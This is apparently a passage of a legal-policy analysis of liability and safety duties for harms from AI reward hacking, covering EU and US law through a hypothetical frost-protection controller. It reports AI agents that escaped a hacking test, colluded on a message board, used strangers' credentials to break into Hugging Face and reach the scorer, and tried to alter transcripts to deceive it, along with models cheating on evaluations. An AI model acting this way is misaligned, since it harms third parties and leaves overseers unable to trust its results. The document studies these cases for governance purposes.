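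If the household can show that its claim is plausible, for instance with weather records and the controller's temperature history, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The company may have to compile new documents, and the court can ask for them in a form a layperson can follow. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. For households in countries whose courts rarely make opponents hand over documents, disclosure may be the most valuable part of the directive.

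A court must presume that the controller was defective in any of these circumstances:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The household shows that the controller breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. Under recital 46, leaving out a log that the law requires is enough.
- The household shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The example in the recitals is a glass bottle that explodes.

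Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect, as burst pipes are of missing frost protection. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the court also presumes a defect or causal link that the household shows to be likely. Under Recital 48, machine learning is one source of such complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or why it is hard to explain.

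The company can rebut all of these presumptions. A record showing that the boiler had no electricity that night would probably be enough. Remaining silent would not help it, though a maker could often win that way under a rule that left the whole burden of proof on the claimant.

### The development-risk defence

Article 11 makes foresight relevant again by letting a maker escape liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the company's own engineers knew. In a 1997 case about the British version of the old defence, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in a local Chinese-language journal. A European maker could not reasonably know of the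 results, so it could still use the defence.

The company's mistaken estimate does not help it here, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, regardless of whether looking for it seemed worth the money. The €300,000 test was available, so the company owes the full €1.2 million, or at least the part that the test would have prevented, although it might have owed nothing in negligence.

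The other half is less certain. Suppose those 50 homes flooded because of a second shortcut, which the controller found only in combination with one brand of heat pump and which the planned test would have missed. If a court asks whether some simulation could have exposed the shortcut, the answer will nearly always be yes, since a controller could do in a simulated house whatever it did in a real one, and the defence would hardly ever succeed. If the court asks instead whether science offered a reliable method for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of, the answer for learning systems is still no, and the defence would protect makers from liability for behaviour that recital 32 makes them responsible for. The recital favours the stricter reading but does not bind the court.

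Article 11 also leaves the timing unclear. It refers to the state of knowledge when the maker put the product on the market "or" during the period in which it kept control, and a maker would choose the earlier moment. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which for a connected controller lasts until the updates stop. Suppose five pipes burst in December, the owners complain, and 95 more burst in January. By January anyone reading the complaints could have discovered the defect. Under the recital's wording, the defence covers at most the December losses, €60,000 out of €1.2 million, so the company has a strong reason to read its complaints and switch frost protection back on.

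Member states may also refuse makers this defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products under the 1985 directive. A state can keep such a rule if it notifies the Commission in time, but a new rule must be limited to specific product categories, justified by the public interest and proportionate. The controller's maker could therefore be liable in one country but not in another.

### Losses outside the directive

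Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for destroyed or corrupted data that they do not use for work. They cannot claim for the defective product itself or for property used only for professional purposes. A household could recover the cost of its ruined floors and of a hotel during repairs, but not the price of the controller or of a laptop used only for work. Home insurers that have paid out can take over the household's claim, and they would probably bring most of the cases.

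Recital 24 states that pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Most of the harm optimisers have caused in other fields is of these kinds.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Pipes burst in a home | Yes |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | No, because only natural persons can claim, and copying data is not destroying it |
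| Learning programs keep petrol prices high | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| A trading program misleads other traders | No, for the same reason |
| Software shows housing ads unevenly | No, because discrimination alone does not count |
| A chatbot contributes to a suicide or a recognised mental illness | Yes, if the court finds the chatbot defective and accepts the causal link |

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have reached some of these losses by helping people who sue under national rules on fault. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and would have presumed that a defendant's breach of a duty of care caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal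 makes little difference to the households with burst pipes. But a business, or an applicant whom a recruitment system wrongly rejected, has to rely on national law, and must usually prove both that the defendant was careless and that this caused the harm. The proposal would have eased only part of that burden, since claimants would still have had to show fault and therefore, in some form, what the defendant should have expected.

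### California's statute on the autonomy defence

If the same pipes burst in Sacramento, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* would apply. The section, passed as Assembly Bill 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Chamber of Commerce and Technet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but the Assembly gave it final approval by 78 votes to none (LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025)).

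The statute removes only one defence, which helps explain the unanimous vote. Companies can still present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and evidence that somebody else was at fault. A company may not tell the jury that it bears no blame because the controller taught itself to switch off frost protection, but it may argue that no reasonable engineer would have expected this. A skilled lawyer will use much the same facts to support the permitted argument, and the statute does not change the calculation that makes testing look not worthwhile at a rate of 0.01 per cent.

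The statute does matter for one argument. When a third person's independent act intervenes between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, courts sometimes hold that it breaks the causal chain. Without the statute, a developer could have argued that its own system was such a third person. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. It also covers people who merely use AI, so if the flood ruins the flat downstairs, the householder cannot answer his neighbour's claim by saying that the controller did it.

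Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a suit that could soon raise this point. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime statute and its Unfair Competition Law, and argues that the company can't avoid responsibility by claiming "an AI did it".

### Reckless design and reckless deployment

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which was still pending in November. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew or had reason to know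 that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could go to court to stop either group.

In an earlier newspaper article, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley described the plan as liability for companies that design agents "in a reckless fashion" and for users who deploy them recklessly. In American criminal law, a reckless person consciously ignores a substantial risk. The test reported for developers, "had reason to know", is easier to meet because it includes those who should have realised but did not. It is closer to negligence and is an unusually low threshold for a crime.

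Liability under the bill would depend on foresight of what a system can do, rather than of the specific act it commits. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, a prosecutor would no longer need to prove that someone intended the agents to enter the servers. OpenAI's knowledge that its models could hack is not in dispute, so the argument would centre on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Prosecutors could not use the bill to bring charges over the break-in itself, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

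The operators' half is harder to interpret because it is unclear what it would mean for software to cause damage recklessly. If courts looked for the agent's own state of mind, they would face the same difficulty that computer-crime law has now. They would more likely ask whether the operator ignored an obvious risk, which is how Hawley explains the provision.

The bill would not cover the burst pipes, because switching off a boiler is not hacking. It would apply if the controller found the energy supplier's password online and used it to lower the household's meter readings, which would also raise its reward. The company might then argue that it had no reason to suspect a heating controller could hack. But if it had built the controller on a general-purpose model whose developer had published the model's hacking scores, a court could reasonably find that the company had reason to know.

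Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Durbin, a Democrat, have proposed a broader bill, the AI LEAD Act. It would class AI systems as products, according to Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Claimants would then not have to argue about whether software is a product, though those alleging defective design would usually still have to argue about reasonable alternatives. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists the claims the bill would allow against developers, which include design defects, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects. States could go further than the federal law. Hawley's bills face opposition in his own party. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that most of the other Republicans at the Senate hearing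 he chaired on 30 September stressed competition with China, and that President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation.

### The case for strict liability

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told that hearing that existing tort and consumer law could help a good deal, since the common law adapts well to new situations. He added that hacking laws may fail because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human wrongdoers, and he encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

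The economic argument for strict liability goes back to Steven Shavell's 1980 paper *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Under negligence, a firm that has taken proper care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no reason to ask whether it should do less of the activity or stop. Suppose the heating company runs the test, and the remaining 50 floods, costing €600,000, all occur in 20,000 mountain homes, an average of €30 per home. Suppose too that each sale there is worth €20 to the company and the buyer together. Every sale then destroys €10 of value, or €200,000 in total, but the company owes nothing in negligence because it tested its product, and it goes on selling. Under strict liability, it pays the €30 and so either stops selling there or finds a better design. If buyers understood the risk, they would refuse to buy, and the sales would stop without strict liability. The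 argument is therefore strongest for dangers that buyers cannot see, such as a shortcut nobody has noticed, and for dangers to people other than the buyer.

Strict liability also affects how much a firm investigates risks. A company that believes the rate is 0.01 per cent has no financial reason to run the €300,000 test, because it expects the test to save only €60,000 under any rule. But suppose its engineers admit a one-in-ten chance that the rate is really 0.1 per cent, and a €20,000 pilot study would tell them. If the study finds the higher rate, the test is worth €300,000 more than it costs. A one-in-ten chance of that gain is worth €30,000, so under strict liability the study is worth paying for. Under negligence the company may be better off not knowing, because the study could turn a reasonable mistake into evidence that it ignored a danger.

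Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, extends the argument to disasters too large for any company to pay for. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he proposes that state legislatures could instruct courts to apply strict liability to specified kinds of AI harm. He would also let courts add punitive damages when the harm is small enough to compensate but the fault behind it could have caused something far worse. Suppose the controllers' shared fault also had a one-in-10,000 chance of switching on every boiler at once and causing a blackout that cost €20 billion. The expected cost of that blackout is €2 million, which adds €20,000 to each €12,000 award when spread over the 100 burst-pipe claims. The company then pays for the risk of a blackout even though none happened.

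A jury would have little basis for the one in 10,000 figure, and the size of the award depends entirely on it. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so a legislature would probably have to authorise this use. Weil's method depends on small accidents that reveal the fault before a disaster does. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he accepts that liability works poorly for very large risks where such accidents are unlikely to come first. He also accepts that some contributions to risk are too indirect for a lawsuit, such as a laboratory publishing research that pushes its rivals to hurry. In a reply to critics for the same institute, he argues for liability over a tax on AI risk because courts can often trace an actual harm to a system and its maker, while nobody can say how much a laboratory's decision adds to the total danger.

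### Objections to strict liability

Insolvency limits a company's losses to what it owns. The table compares what the heating company would pay with €2 million in assets and with €500,000. It treats the expected losses as certain and assumes that a court would find the company negligent if it did not test.

| Assets | Rule | Cost without testing | Cost with testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | Strict liability | €1.2 million | €900,000 |
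| €2 million | Negligence | €1.2 million | €300,000 |
| €500,000 | Strict liability | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| €500,000 | Negligence | €500,000 | €300,000 |

Under strict liability the small company goes bankrupt whether it tests or not, so it has no reason to test. Under negligence, it can save €200,000 by being careful. Strict liability gives it a reason to test only once it has more than €900,000 to lose. This is a serious objection to strict liability where start-ups build products on other firms' models, though it depends on a court knowing the right level of care, which is the weak point of negligence when the danger is new. Compulsory insurance, which the directive does not require, would help because an insurer would charge more to a company that had not tested.

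Insurers can cover house fires easily because they rarely happen together. A learned shortcut is in every copy of the software, so one cold night can cause failures in many homes at once. Suppose the 100 floods a year are an average, made up of 1,000 floods in one hard winter out of ten and none in the other nine. The average cost is still €1.2 million a year, but the insurer has to pay €12 million in a single month. It also has no past losses from which to calculate a premium. The company might have to pay much more than the expected loss of €12 per home, or find no cover at all.

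A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't monitor it, recall it or charge for the risk. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, lists the possible loss of open models among the drawbacks of strict liability. The European Union exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, and instead makes a manufacturer liable if it builds such software into its product. A heating company that used a free model would therefore pay for the floods, rather than the volunteers who wrote the model. This is sensible when there is a solvent manufacturer to sue, but it leaves the victim with nobody to sue when a person downloads an agent and runs it at home.

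One objection to strict liability is that a maker that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit may withdraw a useful product. This objection is weak for the controller. If it saves each household €100 a year, total savings are €10 million against €1.2 million of damage, and adding €12 to the price would hardly deter anyone. The objection is stronger when most of the benefit goes to people who do not buy the product, as with a research tool that helps to find a new medicine.

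Kahn also mentions that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' business. A developer liable for whatever customers do with its model would have a reason to stop selling the model and make the heating controllers itself, so that it could control the risk. Safety might improve, but the companies that now compete to build products on the same model would disappear.

### Treating software as an employee

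An older rule also imposes liability without foresight. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Lawyers applying this rule to AI would ask whether the system was carrying out its assigned task when it caused the harm. A controller that switches off frost protection to save money would clearly meet that test.

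*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) uses agency law, which governs people who act on another's behalf, and the economics of that relationship to describe what goes wrong with AI agents. A person who hires an agent knows less than the agent does about the work, has to leave it some discretion, and relies on its loyalty. In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website with $100,000, but doesn't say whether every way of making the money is acceptable. Human agents have to interpret such orders reasonably. A caretaker told to keep the heating bill down would not let the pipes freeze, because he knows what his employer wants the heating for. On this view, reward hacking is a failure to read instructions as a reasonable agent would.

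The usual remedies transfer less well to AI systems. Principals control human agents by paying for good results, monitoring them and punishing disloyalty. Kolt argues that these methods may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. A hundred thousand controllers adjusting their boilers every few minutes make far more decisions than anyone could supervise, and rewarding them for better results only adds another proxy reward.

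It is also unclear who the employer would be. The household gives the instruction and benefits from the lower bill, while the company trained the controller and can change it. If the household is the employer, it owes compensation to the neighbour downstairs but has nobody to sue for its own pipes, so the analogy protects strangers better than users. American law does not accept the analogy in any case. As Dickinson Wright explains, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, another influential summary of American law, treats a program as an instrument of the person using it. This is bad for companies, because an employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who abandoned his work to pursue his own ends, but nobody can use that defence for a tool.

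One bill includes a duty of loyalty anyway. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A summary of the earlier draft by Senator Mark Warner (2026) would require AI agents to act with a duty of loyalty to their users, in areas such as shopping, personal finance and travel booking, and would restrict what they do with users' data. The bill's main purpose is to let people's agents deal with online platforms for them. Such a duty might cover an agent that secretly favours a retailer, but an agent that pursues its user's stated goal too literally is in a sense loyal. The duty is also owed only to users, and Hugging Face was not a user of the agents involved in the attack.

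### Contracts that pass the loss along

While legislators debate who should be liable, companies are assigning liability by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

Suppose the heating company built its controller on that provider's model. In Europe, the household can sue either company if the model was defective, because Article 15 prevents any contract from limiting what a maker owes an injured person. But the contract still binds the heating company. It will probably have to pay the €1.2 million and recover none of it from the provider, and if the terms include an indemnity, it may have to reimburse whatever the provider pays the households. The loss then falls on the firm that cannot retrain the model, and the provider has less reason to reduce how often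 its models take shortcuts.

The directive expressly permits such an arrangement in only one direction: a larger manufacturer may agree not to reclaim damages from a small software firm. This protects start-ups from ruin and leaves the household's rights intact. National law governs other contracts between businesses. In the United States, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". If Congress passed the bill, customers would have a ground for challenging the harshest terms.

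### Proposals written for specification gaming

*Developing a Liability Framework for Harms Arising from Specification Gaming* (2024), a paper for a workshop on AI governance in Korea, first reviews existing contract, tort and product-liability law, along with compliance standards for data and AI systems that courts could use as benchmarks when they assign liability. It then proposes new rules where existing ones fall short, such as standards for effective reinforcement learning, and new ways to compensate victims, including a fund for specification-gaming incidents.

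A standard for reinforcement learning could work well with the European directive. If EU law required makers to test a heating controller in simulated hard winters, a company that skipped the test would face a presumption that its product was defective, and the household would not have to discuss rewards. A company that passed the test would still be liable if the controller flooded the house, because complying with a safety rule is a defence only when the rule itself caused the defect. For example, controllers trained to comply with a law that required them to cut consumption at peak hours might learn to skip frost protection on the coldest evenings.

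The paper's abstract doesn't specify who would pay into the fund or what would trigger a payment. The directive lets member states set up schemes for victims whom nobody compensates, preferably not with taxpayers' money. The obvious alternative is a levy on makers. If ten companies each sold 100,000 of these untested controllers, a charge of €12 per controller would cover the losses. But a company that then spent €300,000 on testing would save the fund €600,000 and get back only a tenth, €60,000, through a lower levy. A flat levy therefore discourages the testing that strict liability was meant to encourage. To avoid this, the levy would have to rise with each maker's record of harm, as insurance premiums do, but new makers have no record on which to base it.

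Deciding what should trigger payment is harder still. If the fund pays only for specification gaming, the household must prove that its pipes froze because of a learned shortcut, even though a broken sensor or a programming error would have caused the same flood. That restores the problem of proof that the fund was supposed to remove. The American fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose, avoids this problem by listing injuries and the time within which they must appear, and it does not require proof of how the vaccine caused them. A fund for AI could similarly pay for any frozen pipe in a home where a learning controller ran the heating, but it would then also pay for pipes that froze during power cuts, and nobody can list in advance the harms that future shortcuts will cause.

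*Legal Liability for Unavoidable AI Harm Should Depend on Explainability* (2025) treats specification gaming as an unavoidable risk of AI. It uses a game-theoretic model to argue that a developer's liability should fall as its system becomes more explainable, measured against benchmarks that industry develops. This would give developers a reason to build systems that courts can understand. But a household would receive less for the same flood if the system's maker scored well, and Article 15 would not let a member state reduce the household's claim under the directive in this way.

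A narrower fund would fit the European rules better. It would pay only when a court has accepted the development-risk defence or the liable company is bankrupt. Neither condition requires the household to prove why the controller acted as it did, and both limit payment to people who have already sought compensation the ordinary way and received nothing. The fund's cost would depend heavily on how broadly courts interpret the defence. If they excuse makers whenever nobody foresaw the shortcut, the fund would pay for most harm from reward hacking, and the makers would contribute only through the levy.

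## Safety duties for AI developers in the European Union and American states

The European Union's AI Act and several American state laws impose duties on developers while they are still building, testing or selling an AI system, whereas liability rules apply after a shortcut has hurt someone. Most of these duties are management-based, but the laws differ widely on whether a developer must look for shortcuts that nobody has listed, report those it finds, and fix them.

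### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants. Suppose a company trains such software to raise the share of shortlisted applicants whom recruiters invite to interview. The software learns that recruiters nearly always invite applicants who worked at their former firms, so it moves those applicants to the top. Recruiters now invite 50 of every 100 shortlisted applicants instead of 30. The extra 20 are no better at the job, and stronger applicants without the connection drop off the list.

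*Article 9* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's official text with amendments up to July 2026, requires the company to identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights. Anyone could foresee that software rewarded for invitations would copy recruiters' preferences, but few people would have predicted this particular shortcut. A regulator therefore has to decide, as a court does in negligence, whether to describe the risk generally or specifically. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* reads the Act as requiring measures that reflect the state of the art. On that reading, the case for a general description should grow stronger as researchers publish more examples of reward hacking.

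The testing rule may not help, because it requires the company to test the software against metrics and thresholds that the company defined beforehand. If the company set a pass mark of 40 invitations per 100 shortlisted applicants, the software passes because of the shortcut. The company could add a second metric, such as whether recruiters with no connection to the applicants would also invite them, but it would first have to suspect a problem.

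Monitoring after sale is more promising. Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, and Article 9 requires it to evaluate any other risks that those data reveal. Article 9 leaves a gap by requiring corrective measures only for known and foreseeable risks, but it also requires the company to keep repeating the process. A shortcut revealed by monitoring is therefore a known risk in the next round, and the company must then reduce it.

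The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the developer of a high-risk system that keeps learning after sale to limit the risk that biased results will influence what it learns next. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that in such feedback loops, a model's outputs change the data it receives. If the recruitment software keeps learning from invitations, each former colleague it ranks highly and a recruiter then invites becomes further evidence that former colleagues are good choices, and the company would have to counter that effect. The rule does not apply to software that learned the shortcut before sale and then stopped learning. Article 15 also requires resilience to errors and faults, but the software made no error by its own measure.

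The clearest duty to fix an unlisted shortcut comes after serious harm. Under Article 73, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause, a rule that would be hard to follow for a company whose software retrains every night.

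These duties apply whether or not anyone foresaw the harm, but the harm must be grave. The Act counts death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Favouring recruiters' former colleagues is unfair, but it would breach equality law only if it disadvantaged a protected group, for instance because the recruiters' old firms had employed few women.

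The design duties do not apply yet. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The reporting duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it may change little in practice until the other duties begin.

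### Models with systemic risk

Separate rules already apply to general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds duties for models with systemic risk, which any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to have. Their developers must evaluate the models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models against theft. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the article as also requiring developers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, but the European Commission considers that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them.

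These duties have applied since August 2025, although developers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate matters most for unlisted shortcuts, because the Commission can look for them without relying on the company's tests.

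### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following a voluntary code, although following it is not conclusive proof. OpenAI signed the code in 2025 and Meta declined to. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories always to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other risks that could be systemic, drawing on research, past incidents and information about similar models, and write scenarios for how each could come about.

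The list of tendencies that can cause systemic risk covers behaviour close to reward hacking and specification gaming, though the chapter uses neither term. The list includes misalignment with human intent, colluding with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties of a person in the same position. OpenAI's agents displayed all three in July 2026, when they organised on a message board and used strangers' credentials to reach the scorer. The definition of lawlessness avoids the problem with intent that makes computer-crime law a poor fit, because it compares the model's conduct with a person's duties, whatever anyone intended.

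For each systemic risk, a signatory to the Code must run open-ended tests "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours". This resembles the duty of European trading firms to check that an algorithm does not behave in an unintended manner. It is the only rule in the Act or the Code that plainly requires developers to look for shortcuts nobody has listed. Because it applies only to systemic risks, it would not cover a customer support system that closes tickets without solving them, even if this affected a million customers.

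Before releasing a model, a signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. The report must specify how the company intends the model to behave, explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also explain how the company scored its tests. Scoring matters because a model's result can depend mostly on how the testers score the runs in which it cheated, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

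The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the AI Office can see what the model did as well as its score. Five samples would often miss a shortcut. If a model cheats in one run out of 20, the chance that five random runs include a cheat is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

or 23 per cent. If it cheats in one run out of 100, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, and the office would need about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a cheat. The office can ask for more samples. The company must also submit any run that materially informs its understanding of a risk, but it can only do so if it has noticed the run.

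Signatories can still give reward hacking little weight. They set their own risk tiers, which must account for a model's capabilities but need not account for its tendencies, such as reward hacking. A signatory may also skip external evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, it must know of no difference between the two models, including in their tendencies, that would foreseeably and materially raise the risk. A company that has never tested for shortcuts can meet this condition because it has not looked for such differences.

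The Code also requires the kind of test from which OpenAI's agents escaped. Evaluators must bring out a model's full abilities and have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. But the Code's specific measures for isolating a model are meant to stop its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from leaving the company. The Code's only protection for outsiders from a model under test is the general duty to take appropriate safety measures throughout the model's life.

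After a serious cyberattack, a signatory must report within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI made that connection on 20 July, so its deadline would have been 25 July. The signatory must later add an analysis of the root cause, including the model outputs that led to the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The Code does not require a separate report for a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A signatory must consider near misses when it lists risks, and must update its Model Report if one materially undermines the case for the model's safety. The agents' scan of OpenAI's research network on 27 June and their overloading of a shared software service a week later look like near misses. Under the Code, OpenAI should have checked whether its safety case still held. The Code allows "a reasonable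 amount of time" to update the report, however, and OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July.

It is less clear whether these duties applied to most of the agents, which ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, yet Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development. The two provisions are consistent if Article 55 covers only the development of models that a company later releases. On that reading, a company need not report the escape of a prototype it never releases, however much damage the prototype does. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, so the AI Office had a firmer basis for asking questions about them.

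### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report within 15 days of discovery:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
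2. harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
4. a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour

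The break-in at Hugging Face hardly fits the definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or losses near $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. Many of the agents showed interest in altering their transcripts to deceive the scorer, and the exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception probably would not apply because ExploitGym tests hacking. OpenAI could reply that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor, and that investigators found only small trials of tampering. Hundreds of agents breaking into another company might therefore not count as a critical safety incident, even though a model lying to its supervisors without hurting anyone might.

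The definition of catastrophic risk also begins with the words "a foreseeable and material risk". A developer could use this wording to argue that a disaster nobody could have foreseen did not come from a catastrophic risk, and so falls outside the second kind of incident. I expect a court would resist this reading, since the state most needs to hear about the disasters that nobody expected.

California's SB 53 covers developers' internal use of AI models, including testing. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks, by default every three months.

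The developer must also follow its framework, which makes the company's promises legally enforceable. If a framework states that staff will stop any run in which agents leave their test environment, and staff let such a run continue, the company is in breach and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company that promises only to "review" such events faces much less legal risk.

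New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed one version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment repealed and replaced the first version's text (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

The change matters for shortcuts because the first version's definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. That describes the July attack much better than anything in SB 53. The final version largely adopts California's definitions. It sets a shorter deadline for reports, 72 hours, but drops the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according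 to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, adds that the act gives private individuals no right to sue.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Does harm during internal testing count? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruption | Not before sale, except in trials under real-world conditions |
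| AI Act, models with systemic risk (under the Code) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes for a model on the market; doubtful for a prototype that the company never releases |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, if it is one of the four kinds of incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Yes, on much the same terms as in California |

### Audits

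Illinois provides for audits in its SB 315. An outside auditor might find problems that a developer has missed or preferred not to look for, but whether the audit finds shortcuts depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its own framework will pass a company that ran every planned test but never planned one for shortcuts. Reading a few hundred transcripts of successful runs would give the auditor a fair chance of seeing how the model succeeded.

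AB 1405, a California bill that Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. This would have addressed a weakness in auditing, since developers usually choose and pay their auditors, as Meta did with the reviewer of its advertising system.

SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it the same year, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers would have had a defence against injury claims if their model was certified when the injury occurred. This would have given them a strong reason to seek certification, but it is a poor rule for unlisted shortcuts. Certifiers would have tested for known problems, so victims of unknown ones would have borne the loss, and developers would have had less reason to search for such problems. Lowering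 certified developers' penalties without affecting victims' claims would keep most of the incentive to seek certification.

### Technical standards

Such laws usually rely on technical standards for the details. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission cited delays in these standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks.

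No widely used standard yet specifies how to test for reward hacking. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC discuss it in a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety (TR 5469), but technical reports set no requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI within an organisation, governs a company's risk process but does not prescribe particular tests.

A useful standard could start with precautions that researchers have already tried and that don't require anyone to predict the next shortcut. It might require developers to keep the grader's files out of the model's reach, one of the measures that reduced shortcuts in Thaman's experiments. It could also set how many successful runs a person must read, and require developers to publish scores with and without the runs in which the model cheated.

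### Federal drafts and the White House accord

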